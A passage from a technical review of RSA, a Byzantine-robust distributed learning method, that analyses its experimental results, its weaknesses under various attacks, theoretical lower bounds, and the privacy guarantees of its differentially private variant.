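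In the **same-value attack**, every Byzantine worker sends a vector whose entries are all 100. RSA and the geometric median stayed close to ideal SGD with four attackers and did almost as well with eight. Krum and the coordinate-wise median did worse with four, and the gap widened with eight.

Plain SGD also withstood this attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to the special structure of softmax regression. The attack shifts all 7,840 weights by the same amount, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

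The attack is similarly mild for RSA. Each attacker pushes every weight up by the full αλ, but this too is an equal shift that does not alter the predictions. The only remaining effect is indirect. When the master's weights are all too high, more of the regular workers' signs are the same, so they carry less information about the data. The coordinate-wise median is not protected in this way. With eight of the twenty values at 100, it lies between the tenth and eleventh smallest of the twelve regular values, and its error differs from weight to weight.

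In the **sign-flipping attack**, each Byzantine worker computes the message it would send if it were regular and multiplies it by −4. Plain SGD failed with four and with eight attackers. Gradients on evenly distributed data are similar, so four attackers cancel the sixteen regular workers (16 − 4 × 4 = 0), and eight turn the sum into −20 times a typical gradient (12 − 4 × 8 = −20). RSA, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median performed similarly, with the coordinate-wise median slightly behind.

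Flipping the sign of messages makes the master's updates increase the loss in gradient methods, but in RSA the message is a model, so the effect is different. Suppose a weight is 0.3 in both the master's model and the attacker's local model. The attacker sends −1.2, and the master lowers its weight by αλ. If the weight is −0.3, the attacker sends 1.2 and the master raises its weight by the same amount. As long as the two models agree in sign, the q attackers pull every weight of the master towards zero, just as an extra regulariser λq‖x0‖₁ would. This can weaken the classifier, but it does not push it towards any particular wrong digit.

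In the **Gaussian attack**, each entry of a Byzantine message is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero. The paper's text gives the distribution as N(0, g²) with g = 10,000, so the standard deviation is 10,000. The captions give only "c=10000", using the letter that stands for the repeated value in the same-value attack. Plain SGD failed. RSA and the geometric median did about equally well, and both did better than Krum and the coordinate-wise median.

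Numbers this large almost always lie far above or far below the master's weights, so RSA's master in effect receives a random sign for each weight. These signs mostly cancel out. With the published settings and 5,000 rounds, eight attackers who always pushed a weight the same way could move it by about 0.16, but random pushes typically move it by only about 0.001.

The geometric median also withstands random noise easily on a larger model. Zuo and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. Their method is based on the geometric median, and its accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.1 per cent when users holding 40 per cent of the data sent standard normal noise. The accuracy of plain averaging fell from 80.0 to 10.0 per cent, the rate of guessing, when the users sending noise held just 10 per cent of the data.

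Each of the three 2019 attacks either sends messages far outside the normal range or enlarges them fourfold. RSA's sign function discards the messages' size, leaving directions that are harmless, random or towards zero. The tests confirm that large messages do not break RSA, as the influence bound implies, but they provide little evidence about attackers who choose their directions carefully.

### One digit for each pair of workers

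The heterogeneous test matters most for RSA's original purpose. Li and colleagues used the split that gives each pair of workers one digit, and had every Byzantine worker copy the message of the same regular worker. Later papers call this the mimic attack. It exaggerates the importance of one regular worker's data, even though none of the messages is abnormal.

The regular workers have no examples of the digits held by the Byzantine workers. With four Byzantine workers, two digits are missing, so the best possible accuracy is about 0.8. With eight, four digits are missing, and the best possible accuracy falls to about 0.6.

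With four attackers, Krum failed, and RSA did better than the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median. With eight, all three of those rules failed, while RSA came close to the best possible accuracy. Krum failed because it always uses a single worker's gradient, and here each worker had data for only one digit. RSA's local models preserve the contributions of all the regular workers.

This result supports the argument for combining models instead of gradients. The support would be stronger with a comparison to plain SGD, which Li and colleagues do not mention in discussing this test. With eight attackers copying one worker, ten of the twenty messages concern the same digit: those from the attackers, the copied worker and its partner. Plain averaging would be like training on a data set in which one digit makes up half of the data. Softmax regression can often cope with this imbalance,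 so plain SGD might have done well here too.

### Running time, penalty weight and choice of norm

Li and colleagues measured running time over 5,000 rounds with eight same-value attackers. The geometric median was slowest because of its iterative approximation. Krum was second slowest; with twenty workers, it has to compare 190 pairs of messages. RSA and the coordinate-wise median were nearly as fast as ideal SGD. RSA's only extra work is computing the signs. All the processes ran on one computer, so these times don't include sending messages over a real network.

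They then varied λ under the same attack, tuning the step size by hand. Accuracy was best at intermediate values and poor at both ends of the range. This fits the trade-off in choosing λ, since a small value slows agreement and a large one gives attackers more influence.

The comparison of norms measured the variance of the regular workers' local models as well as accuracy. This variance is small when the workers agree. The l1 and l2 versions had similar accuracy, with eight same-value attackers and without any, but the l2 version brought the local models closer together. The l-infinity version had the lowest accuracy and the largest variance, although its λ was 51 without attackers and 20 with them, compared with at most 1.4 for the l2 version.

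The attack put the l-infinity version at a disadvantage. With the l1 and l2 penalties, a vector of 100s pushes all the weights almost equally, which leaves the predictions unchanged. With the l-infinity penalty, the whole push goes to the master's lowest weight, the one furthest from 100, which changes the digits' scores relative to each other. The attack cannot be the only reason for the poor result, because the l-infinity version was also the worst without attackers.

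### Settings that changed with the attack

The table lists the settings of the l1 version in the main tests. The last column, calculated from the other two, is αλ, the most that one worker can change a weight in the first round.

| Test | Byzantine workers | λ | Step size in round k | Largest first push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.1 | 0.003/√k | 0.0003 |
| Same value | 4 and 8 | 0.07 | 0.001/√k | 0.00007 |
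| Sign flipping | 4 | 0.07 | 0.001/√k | 0.00007 |
| Sign flipping | 8 | 0.01 | 0.0003/√k | 0.000003 |
| Gaussian | 4 and 8 | 0.07 | 0.002/√k | 0.00014 |
| Copying, one digit per pair | 4 and 8 | 0.5 | 0.0005/√k | 0.00025 |

Across these tests, λ varies by a factor of 50, the step size by a factor of 10, and the largest push by a factor of 100. An operator cannot tune λ or the step size to an unknown attack, so the accuracies show what RSA can achieve with well-chosen settings. They may be much higher than an operator would get.

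Some of the changes are easier to justify than others. An operator may know that the data are heterogeneous and choose a larger λ for that reason. On evenly distributed data, the experiments used λ = 0.07 for every combination of attack and number of attackers except sign flipping with eight attackers. Li and colleagues do not report how RSA would have done in that case with the settings for four attackers, though a wrong guess might have done the most harm there.

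The settings for that exception are so extreme that all twenty workers together can move a weight by at most 0.0084 over 5,000 rounds. Good accuracy is still possible because the prediction depends only on which digit scores highest, not on how large the scores are.

Li and colleagues also adjusted the competing methods' step sizes by hand to get the best results. The comparison is therefore not simply biased towards RSA, although RSA had one more setting to adjust. The later *Byzantine-Robust Variance-Reduced Federated Learning over Distributed Non-i.i.d. Data* (2020) also tunes all the parameters of its benchmarks, including RSA, by hand.

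### Smaller and better-aimed attacks

Researchers have since developed attacks that stay close to the regular messages or exploit the direction in which the regular workers are moving. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) gives definitions of two common ones:

- In **A Little Is Enough** (ALIE or LIE), the attackers compute the mean and the standard deviation of the regular messages in each coordinate. They all send the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, small enough for the message to look normal. The multiple depends on the numbers of workers and attackers.
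- In **inner-product manipulation** (IPM), they send the mean of the regular messages times 1 − γ. When γ is above 1, this points in the opposite direction to the mean. The paper searches for the γ that moves the result of the robust rule furthest from the regular mean in each round.

A third attack, **Min-Max**, shifts the mean of the regular messages as far as possible in a harmful direction. The shifted mean must be no further from any regular message than the two most distant regular messages are from each other.

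*Stochastic Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* criticizes RSA as sensitive to small deviations and supports this with a small case study. Under an attack with small values, RSA had a larger lasting error than the paper's own algorithm. Under an attack with large values, neither algorithm had any lasting error. The small values therefore harmed RSA more than the large ones, which is the opposite of what happens with plain averaging. The paper does not claim to have found the most harmful attack on either algorithm.

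*Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Dong, 2026) reports a much larger comparison of twelve methods, including the l2 version of RSA. Ten regular and two Byzantine workers trained softmax regression on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format. The data were heterogeneous, with each class split randomly and very unevenly among the workers. All methods ran for 2,000 rounds with the same batches of 32 images, and Dong repeated the main comparison with 20 random seeds. Unlike in the 2019 tests, every regular worker had its own regulariser, which made the losses strongly convex, as the theory requires.

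Dong also avoids tuning the methods to the attack. Dong scored six candidate settings for each method on separate validation data, in runs without an attack and with the IPM and ALIE attacks, and fixed the best one before the main tests. The Min-Max attack was not used to choose the settings. The attackers adapted Min-Max to each method by imitating the quantities that the master adds up, which for RSA are the workers' pulls on the master's model.

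The table gives the mean accuracy, in per cent, of RSA, four of the older rules and FRPG-CS, one of Dong's two new algorithms. Like RSA, FRPG-CS uses a penalty to limit each worker's influence, but its workers send only selected parts of their messages.

| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, Min-Max | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, l2 version | 88.5 | 85.8 | 78.2 | 73.7 |
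| Geometric median | 88.9 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 74.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 89.4 | 81.1 | 76.8 | 70.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 81.3 | 65.7 | 72.4 | 63.6 |
| Krum | 80.4 | 65.9 | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| FRPG-CS | 88.6 | 88.5 | 78.5 | 78.4 |

RSA performed well under attack with settings chosen in advance. It lost 2.7 points on MNIST and 4.5 on Fashion-MNIST, whereas Krum and the coordinate-wise median lost more than 14 points on MNIST and more than 8 on Fashion-MNIST. Under attack, RSA ranked fourth of the twelve methods on MNIST and sixth on Fashion-MNIST. As in 2019, the geometric median came closest to RSA among the older rules. RSA was about a point ahead on MNIST and a point behind on Fashion-MNIST, and both gaps are smaller than the variation between seeds.

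Both of Dong's new algorithms beat RSA under attack, and the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. FRPG-CS's lead does not seem to come from a better penalty. With the same penalty but complete messages from its workers, its accuracy on MNIST was 86.0 per cent, almost the same as RSA's. Accuracy rose to 88.5 per cent when workers sent only 16 of the 157 blocks into which Dong divides each message, and was still 88.3 per cent when the 16 blocks were chosen at random and were the same for all workers. RSA might also improve if its workers sent fewer blocks, but these runs do not test that.

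RSA fared worse when Dong limited how much each regular worker could upload. With a limit of 8 MiB, its accuracy under attack was 79.8 per cent on MNIST and 67.2 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 88.4 and 78.1 per cent for FRPG-CS. The l2 version sends 7,850 64-bit numbers per round, so it reaches the limit after about 133 rounds. The l1 version with sign messages would need only about 1.9 MiB for all 2,000 rounds. The result therefore counts against the l2 version but leaves open how well the l1 version would do.

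These are the most informative figures for RSA under a modern attack, but they come from Dong, who proposed a competing method and implemented all the benchmarks. Only a sixth of the workers were Byzantine, compared with a fifth or two fifths in the 2019 tests. Dong also points out that the attacks may differ in strength between methods, because each method allows different messages.

### Little evidence from deeper networks

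Both comparisons use a linear classifier. Deep networks have nonconvex losses and many more weights that attackers can influence at once. Apart from tests of RSA's extensions, such as the private version by Zhu and Ling, there is little evidence of how RSA performs on them. Outside image classification, *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) applied RSA to mobile-network traffic in Milan. With 10 per cent malicious clients, RSA predicted traffic more accurately than its private version, which adds random noise. This comparison does not show how RSA ranks against robust gradient rules.

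Several recent benchmarks with deeper networks and stronger attacks omit RSA. *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (2025) tests seven robust rules, including MultiKrum, the coordinate-wise median and centred clipping, but not RSA. It uses ALIE, IPM, Min-Max and mimic attacks, among others, on CIFAR-10, a subset of the ImageNet photographs and a collection of handwritten characters. Zuo and colleagues also omit RSA.

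Good results on MNIST do not guarantee success on harder tasks. In 2019, the geometric median matched RSA on evenly distributed MNIST data. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of photographs, with 30 per cent malicious workers. Two methods based on the geometric median could not train effectively under the Min-Max attack or under Min-Sum, a variant that limits the total distance to the regular messages. The 2026 paper's own method did better, but unlike RSA, it needs a small trusted dataset at the master.

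Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, tested centred clipping, which is related to RSA's l2 version, with 200 clients, up to 40 per cent of them malicious. In their hardest tests with reversed gradients on CIFAR-10, centred clipping diverged, while their own method reached 59.4 per cent accuracy and the best of the other methods reached 56.2 per cent. RSA may not fail in the same way, because it combines models whereas centred clipping combines gradients. But the result shows that limiting each worker's influence is not enough by itself to keep a deep network's training stable.

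## What a bounded influence does not prevent

By construction, no message in RSA can move a coordinate of the master's model by more than αλ in one step. The case for RSA is that the damage to the trained model is therefore bounded, because what matters is how many workers attack and not what they send. These conclusions require further conditions, most of which concern the regular workers.

### From one step to a whole training run

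Suppose there is no f0 and the q Byzantine workers outnumber the r regular ones. Suppose also that, in some coordinate, every attacker sends a value below x0 in every round. The attackers then add q to the master's sum of signs, and the regular workers can subtract at most r, so the master lowers the coordinate by at least αλ(q − r) per round. Once the coordinate is below all the regular local models, it falls by exactly this amount each round, indefinitely.

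With eight regular and twelve Byzantine workers, λ = 0.07 and a constant step size of 0.001, the master moves by 0.00028 per round, which adds up to 1.4 after 5,000 rounds and 280 after a million. With the schedule 0.001/√k from the 2019 tests, the drift is only 0.039 after 5,000 rounds and 0.56 after a million, but it still grows without bound.

When q is smaller than r, the regular workers can stop the drift. Each one pulls the master back with a strength equal to the slope of its own loss, up to λ. Together they can pull with a strength of up to λr, which exceeds the attackers' λq, so the master stops where their slopes add up to λq. When q is larger than r, stopping the drift would take an average slope above λ, but the penalty passes on at most λ from each worker.

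A majority of regular workers does not prevent drift in weights where their losses are flat. For example, if a pixel is blank in all the regular workers' images, their losses do not depend on its ten weights, so the local models follow the master. When the r + 1 copies are summed, the pulls between the master and the regular workers cancel, leaving only the attackers' push. Their average drifts by αλq/(r + 1) per round, so a larger majority slows the drift but does not stop it. The attackers could raise the pixel's weight for "three" and lower the other nine, so that images with ink there tend to be classified as threes. A test set in which the pixel is almost always blank would not reveal this.

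Only the regulariser f0 opposes such a drift. With the f0 from the 2019 tests, λ = 0.07 and q = 8 attackers, the weights would stop at λq/μ0 = 56, so the high error floor in the convergence theorems is realistic for these coordinates. However, in 5,000 rounds with the 2019 schedule, the copies would move by only about 0.006 on average.

*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that no algorithm, RSA included, can give a meaningful guarantee when half or more of the workers are Byzantine. RSA at least fails slowly, whereas a single attacker can move plain SGD anywhere in one round. But slow damage is harder to notice. Karimireddy and colleagues describe attacks that add a consistent bias in every round, too small to stand out in any of them, until training diverges.

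### Near-even votes

The master adds up signs, so a worker whose model differs from x0 by 0.0001 affects the update as much as one whose model differs by 1. Suppose seven of twelve regular workers have a value above x0 in some coordinate and five have a value below it. The signs of x0 − xi add up to 5 − 7 = −2, and the master raises the coordinate by 2αλ. If four Byzantine workers join and send values just below x0, the sum becomes +2 and the master lowers the coordinate by the same amount.

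Attackers can reverse any vote whose margin is smaller than q and can produce a tie when it equals q. Margins this small are common when the regular workers have no shared tendency. If each of the twelve is equally likely to be above or below x0, independently of the others, four attackers determine the direction in 61 per cent of the coordinates and can stop the master in another 24 per cent.

The lasting harm from this depends on how far apart the regular models are. If they are almost equal, the master soon passes all of them, and all twelve regular workers then vote against the four attackers. Heterogeneous data can keep the models apart. Suppose seven workers have the loss ½(x − 1)² and five have the loss ½(x + 1)², with no f0. The target is 1/6, or about 0.17, and the consensus threshold λ0 is 7/6. The table shows where the master settles when four attackers always push the same way.

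| λ | No attack | Attackers push up | Attackers push down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.99 | −0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.93 | −0.70 |
| 7/6 | 0.17 | 0.83 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1.83 | −1.50 |

The attackers' pushes are weakest at λ = 0.1, but they still move the master almost all the way from one camp's model to the other's. The weak penalty lets each camp keep its own model, so the master follows whichever side has more votes. A penalty at the threshold makes the camps compromise, so the same four attackers do less damage. In this example, lowering λ as a precaution increases the damage attackers can do in the worst case.

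The best defence of the sign messages is that, over many rounds, they convey the size of the slope of a worker's loss. Near consensus, a worker's signs switch back and forth, and their average equals this slope divided by λ. A worker with a slope of 0.4 therefore has twice the influence of one with a slope of 0.2. But an attacker can send +1 every round, regardless of any slope. If λ = 0.5, the attacker has as much influence as two and a half regular workers with slopes of 0.2.

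### Copying a regular worker

In the copying attack from the 2019 tests, all q Byzantine workers send the messages of one regular worker, say worker 1. Their signs then have the same average as its own. Provided that λ is large enough for consensus, the master then settles where

∇f0 + (the sum of the regular workers' gradients) + q∇f1 = 0.

If q attackers copy worker 1, training produces the model it would produce if worker 1's data counted q + 1 times. In the example with two camps, four attackers that copy one of the five workers at −1 turn a majority of seven to five into a minority of seven to nine, and the master moves from 0.17 to −0.125.

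A constant push would do more damage than copying, and only the push's damage would grow with λ. But the master cannot filter out copies by their content, because each is a message that a regular worker sent. Deleting exact duplicates would not help for long, since the attackers could add a little noise to the copies.

Karimireddy and colleagues also give a rule for choosing the worker to copy. During roughly the first pass through the data, the attackers find the direction in which the regular messages vary most. They then copy the worker that lies furthest out in that direction. The table shows the resulting accuracy, in per cent, of a convolutional network on MNIST with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. The last column adds the bucketing step described earlier, in which the master first averages the messages in random pairs.

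| Rule | Evenly distributed data | Data sorted by digit | Sorted by digit, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 |

The plain mean did best on the sorted data because it still counts every other worker when one worker is counted six times, while Krum and the medians can ignore whole groups of workers. This test did not include RSA, but with a large λ RSA should behave like the mean, which fits its good result in the 2019 copying experiment.

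Bucketing helped the three weakest rules, but it has no worst-case guarantee. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that in some rounds the random groups may be as different from each other as the individual messages were, and that attackers can concentrate their attacks on those rounds. RSA's master could average whole local models in pairs before taking signs, but with twelve regular workers and four attackers, the attackers might then control four of the eight votes.

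### Following the protocol on false data

Some attackers can't alter the messages. Peng and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that users of a secure government or university email system help train. A malicious user can't tamper with the software but can mark spam as legitimate. In this attack, called label poisoning, the worker computes and sends everything correctly, but from data with false labels.

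Whether a robust rule helps depends on how unusual the poisoned gradients are. Let ξ be the largest distance between a regular worker's gradient and the mean of the regular gradients, P the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and that mean, and δ = q/m the share of poisoned workers. Peng and colleagues prove that SGD with momentum has a long-run error of order δ²P² if the master uses the plain mean, and of order ρ²ξ² if it uses a robust rule. The constant ρ measures the quality of the rule, whose output must lie within ρ times the largest distance between a regular message and the mean of the regular messages.

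No rule can have ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ) when δ is less than a third, or below 1 when δ is a third or more. The hidden constants in the two error bounds are the same, so the mean has the better bound whenever δP is smaller than ρξ. With 10 per cent of workers poisoned, even the best possible robust rule has ρ = 0.125, and the mean's bound is better if P is less than 1.25ξ.

The result therefore requires that the poisoned workers follow the protocol and that the regular workers differ from each other about as much as the poisoned workers differ from the regular ones. For softmax regression with non-negative inputs, Peng and colleagues show that P and ξ are of the same order when every regular worker holds one class of its own. With ten classes and nine regular workers whose images are similarly bright, their inequalities still allow P to be almost eight times ξ, which would be too large for the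 mean to do better. In the experiments, the measured values of P and ξ were close.

Those experiments used ten workers, one of them poisoned. In one attack, the poisoned worker changed every label b to 9 − b, and in the other it used the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. With one class per worker, the plain mean was the most accurate rule for softmax regression and a small neural network on MNIST, and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. All the rules were less accurate than training without an attack. Part of this gap was unavoidable because the poisoned worker held all the images of its class.

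On evenly distributed MNIST data, the mean was clearly the worst rule for softmax regression. Peng and colleagues also varied the heterogeneity and the share of flipped labels in a test with the small network. The mean performed best at the most extreme heterogeneity for every share, and at the next level for every share up to 80 per cent. Its advantage is therefore limited to very heterogeneous data. By contrast, LFighter, a defence designed for label poisoning, works well only if the regular workers' data are alike, because it groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser cluster.

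Peng and colleagues did not test RSA, but Theorem 1 indicates how it would behave. RSA treats a poisoned worker that follows the protocol as a regular worker with the wrong loss. If λ is at least as large as every slope at the joint minimum of all m losses, RSA converges to that minimum, as plain averaging does. The limit on each worker's influence then gives no protection against false labels. On very heterogeneous data this may be the better outcome, because a smaller λ would also limit the regular workers with rare data.

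### Absent workers and fake identities

In the algorithm of Li and colleagues, every worker sends the master a message in every round. But phones are often switched off or out of reach, while attackers have every reason to report. If twelve regular workers each report in half of the rounds, they cast six votes per round on average, while eight attackers who report in every round cast eight. With r regular workers and q attackers, the attackers have the majority on average once q exceeds r times the share of rounds in which a regular worker reports.

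The master could reuse an absent worker's last message. This works better when workers send whole models than when they send signs, because the master can compare a stored model with its current x0. A stored sign keeps moving x0 in the same direction even after x0 has passed the worker's model.

A worker that returns after an absence can also take a long time to catch up with the master. While one of twenty workers is away, the other nineteen can move the master by up to 19αλ per round, but the penalty moves the returning worker back by only αλ per round. After missing 100 rounds, it could need 1,900 to catch up, unless its own loss also moves it toward the master. Resetting its local model to x0 would avoid the delay but erase the difference from x0 that the worker had learned from its own data. Li and colleagues do not analyse or test missing workers, so it is unclear how much this matters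 in practice.

A more basic threat is the Sybil attack, in which one attacker registers many fake identities. The limit αλ applies to each account, so an attacker with k accounts can move a coordinate by kαλ. Three accounts are enough to reverse the vote of seven to five, and thirteen outnumber twelve regular workers. RSA's central property, that only the number of attackers matters, is reassuring only where identities are hard to obtain, because it becomes a weakness when anyone can register.

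Defenders reply that any rule relying on a majority of regular workers has the same weakness, and that a group of hospitals or banks can verify its members. Verification is harder for an app that anyone can download. It also does not protect against false data, as the email example shows.

### Lower bounds for any method

Part of the damage is unavoidable, because honest workers with rare data can look exactly like attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. It uses the earlier measure of heterogeneity, G², which has to hold at every possible model. For any training algorithm, there are strongly convex losses with constant μ for which the excess loss is at least of order

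δG²/μ.

The excess loss is the amount by which the average regular loss exceeds its minimum. More rounds or more gradients don't reduce the bound.

Allouah and colleagues object that a fixed G does not exist even for simple least-squares problems. If one worker has the loss ½x² and another has a constant loss, their slopes are x and 0, and the difference grows without limit. They therefore allow the average squared distance to be as large as

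G² + B²‖∇f(x)‖²,

where f is the average regular loss and B describes how quickly the workers' disagreement grows with its gradient. Under this condition, a method can guarantee a bounded error only if q/m is below 1/(2 + B²), and its excess loss is then at least

G²q / (8μ(m − (2 + B²)q)).

The limit 1/(2 + B²) is called the breakdown point. It is the usual one half when B = 0, but falls to one fifth when B² = 3, so twenty workers could then tolerate only three attackers. Allouah and colleagues also prove that a robust form of gradient descent attains an error of this order.

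The proof uses three groups of workers. For example, suppose that four of twenty workers have the loss ½(x − 100)², four have the loss ½x², and the remaining twelve have the almost flat loss x²/2000. The master knows that four workers are Byzantine, but not which. If the attackers are the four with the loss ½x², the target is 99.7. If they are the four with the loss ½(x − 100)², the target is 0. All the messages can be the same in both cases, so any answer is wrong by almost 50 or more in at least one of them. The other twelve workers are regular and form a majority, but their losses are too flat to move the target much. Here B² is close to 3, and the attackers' share is exactly one fifth. If the twelve losses are even flatter, the two minima can be arbitrarily far apart.

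In this example, λ determines only how RSA divides its error between the two cases. With λ = 60, the master settles at 49.9, about 50 away from either target. With λ = 1, it settles at 1.0, which is off by about 1 if the attackers prefer 100 and by almost 99 if they prefer 0.

Peng and colleagues add a lower bound that holds even if the attackers only mislabel their data. The squared length of the gradient, averaged over the rounds, is at least of order δ² times the smaller of P² and ξ². The bound δG²/μ has a factor of δ instead of δ², but it measures heterogeneity by the average squared distance from the mean, G², which can itself grow with δ. If a share δ of the workers is at a distance ξ from the mean and the others are close to it, G² is about δξ², so δG² is about δ²ξ².

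RSA's floor in the convergence theorems grows with λ²q²d, and heterogeneity enters only through the λ needed for consensus. A direct comparison is possible for losses of the form ½‖x − ai‖² without f0. With the l2 version, all regular workers stay in consensus under any constant attack if

λ ≥ ξr/(r − q).

At the smallest such λ, the attackers can shift the model by at most λq/r = ξq/(m − 2q). The factor q/(m − 2q) equals δ/(1 − 2δ), the smallest ρ that a robust rule can have when δ is below one third. In this simple case, RSA therefore matches the best possible rule for combining gradients, as long as the operator knows both ξ and q.

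The l1 version can do much worse in high dimensions, because a λ chosen for one steep coordinate applies to every coordinate. The shift can then be up to √d times as long, which is 89 times for the MNIST classifier.

The theorems of Li and colleagues contain no breakdown point, but this does not contradict Allouah and colleagues. As the minima in the three-group example move apart, both the threshold λ0 and the error that RSA's theorems permit grow. The 2026 lower bounds of Ruan and colleagues concern SGD with robust gradient rules and do not apply to RSA. For networks without a master, Yang and Ghaderi (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, prove an error floor of order δξ²/γ², where δ is the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours around any regular worker and γ is smaller for poorly connected networks.

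The lower bounds have one important exception. If a single model minimises every regular worker's loss, G can be zero, and error can then be avoided entirely below the breakdown point. Large neural networks often come close to meeting this condition. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that suitable robust rules converge to an exact solution when G is zero and B²δ is small enough, and they found that B² fell as they enlarged their network.

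Their proof needs a rule whose error shrinks as the regular messages become more alike. RSA with a fixed λ lacks this property, since attackers have just as much influence when all the regular workers agree. The operator would have to reduce λ during training to benefit from the agreement.

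## Later versions: private signs, networks without a master, and faster solvers

Since 2019, several new methods have built on RSA's penalty. Most of this work comes from the researchers who proposed RSA, so independent evidence is scarce. The new methods still cap each worker's influence and keep most of RSA's weaknesses, but they change how much workers reveal about their data, who combines the models, and how fast training converges.

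### Private signs

Even when workers send only signs, a master that follows the protocol could try to reconstruct some of their data from the thousands of messages it receives. Zhu and Ling designed DP-RSA, a version of RSA, to protect workers from such a master. "DP" stands for differential privacy, the standard mathematical definition of privacy in data analysis.

The definition compares two datasets that differ in a single record, for example one photograph. A randomised procedure is differentially private with privacy loss ε if, for every set O of possible outputs,

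Pr[output in O, given the first dataset] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output in O, given the second dataset].

For ε = 0.2, e^ε is about 1.22, so one record can raise the probability of any output by at most 22 per cent. An observer can therefore learn little from the output about whether the record is in the data. A weaker version of the definition adds a small constant to the right-hand side, which allows the bound to fail in rare cases. Zhu and Ling claim the stronger version, without the constant.

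In their simpler mechanism, a regular worker reverses each entry of its sign message with probability p, independently of the other entries. The master cannot tell whether any particular sign is genuine, but the average over many messages still shows the trend. The true sign is (1 − p)/p times as likely as the false one, so the privacy loss for one sign is

ε = ln((1 − p)/p), which gives p = 1/(1 + e^ε).

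The table converts the three privacy losses that Zhu and Ling tested into flip probabilities p. The last two columns follow from the average of a noisy sign, which is 1 − 2p times the true sign.

| Privacy loss for one sign | Flip probability p | Average pull of a regular worker | Regular workers needed to balance one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.10λ | 10.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20λ | 5.1 |
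| 1.38 | 0.20 | 0.60λ | 1.7 |

A Byzantine worker has no reason to flip its signs, so it can pull with the full strength λ in every round. One test had 27 regular workers and three Byzantine ones. At a privacy loss of 0.2, even when all 27 regular workers agree, their combined pull averages only 2.7λ, and the three attackers can outweigh it with 3λ.

In the second mechanism, the worker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x0 − xi before taking the signs and sending them. The probability that a sign flips now depends on how far apart the models are in that coordinate. It is 46 per cent if they differ by a tenth of σ, 16 per cent if they differ by σ, and 2 per cent if they differ by 2σ. On average, the worker's pull rises smoothly from −λ to λ, much like the slope of the Huber loss, instead of jumping between them at a tie.

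### How far the privacy guarantee reaches

In their extended version, Zhu and Ling's proof for the flipping mechanism compares the probabilities of a single sign, but a message contains d signs. If one record changes the true value of k signs, the k probability ratios multiply, and the privacy loss of the message can reach kε. Their image classifier has 368,000 parameters, so at ε = 0.2 the loss can reach 73,600, which is too large to provide any protection.

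One record normally affects only the signs of coordinates where the two models are almost equal, but such coordinates are common near consensus. To guarantee a privacy loss of 0.2 for the whole message in the worst case, the flip probability would have to be within about 0.0000001 of one half, and the message would then give the master almost no information.

The guarantee for the Gaussian mechanism covers the whole message. It requires σ to exceed both 4Δ/ε and two thirds of the largest coordinate of x0 − xi. The sensitivity Δ is the greatest distance that changing one record can move x0 − xi. Zhu and Ling set Δ = 2αM, where M is an upper bound on the length of a gradient, because replacing a record changes one gradient by at most 2M.

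The proof adds up the privacy losses of all d coordinates, but it wrongly bounds the sum of the coordinates' changes by √2 times the length of the vector of changes. The correct factor is √d. For example, suppose there are 100 coordinates, σ is just above 4Δ/ε, the local model equals the master's, and one record would raise every coordinate of x0 − xi by Δ/10, which moves the vector by Δ. The logarithm of the probability ratio is then about 0.02ε for each entry of −1, so it is about 2ε for a message that consists only of −1 entries, twice the stated maximum. With 368,000 coordinates it would be about 120ε.

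Such a message is extremely unlikely, so the weaker version of differential privacy still holds. A textbook theorem on normally distributed noise guarantees this when σ = 4Δ/ε and ε is below 1, with an added constant of about 0.0004. Taking signs afterwards reveals nothing more. The workers in the tests held 2,000 or 2,500 images each, so the constant is about one divided by the number of records, and practitioners usually require a much smaller one.

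Both guarantees apply to a single round. In the longer of the two main tests, each worker went through its 2,500 images 80 times in batches of eight, which takes 25,000 rounds. Adding up a privacy loss of 0.4 per round gives 10,000. Zhu and Ling mention sharper accounting methods that would give a smaller total, but they do not report that total.

Another difficulty is that RSA's local models retain a record's effect across rounds. The sensitivity 2αM covers only the record's effect on a single gradient, but sign messages in later rounds also depend on the record. In the usual private form of SGD, workers compute each gradient at the shared model and keep no hidden local model.

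### Noise and attacks together

For the nonconvex theorem described earlier, privacy noise adds a second part to the error floor, which is now of order

λ²d [ q² + p²(r² + r) ].

With the Gaussian mechanism, p is the largest flip probability of any coordinate. For 18 regular and two Byzantine workers, q² is 4, while the noise part in the brackets is 69, 55 or 14 at the three privacy levels, so protecting the workers' privacy adds more to the bound than the attackers do.

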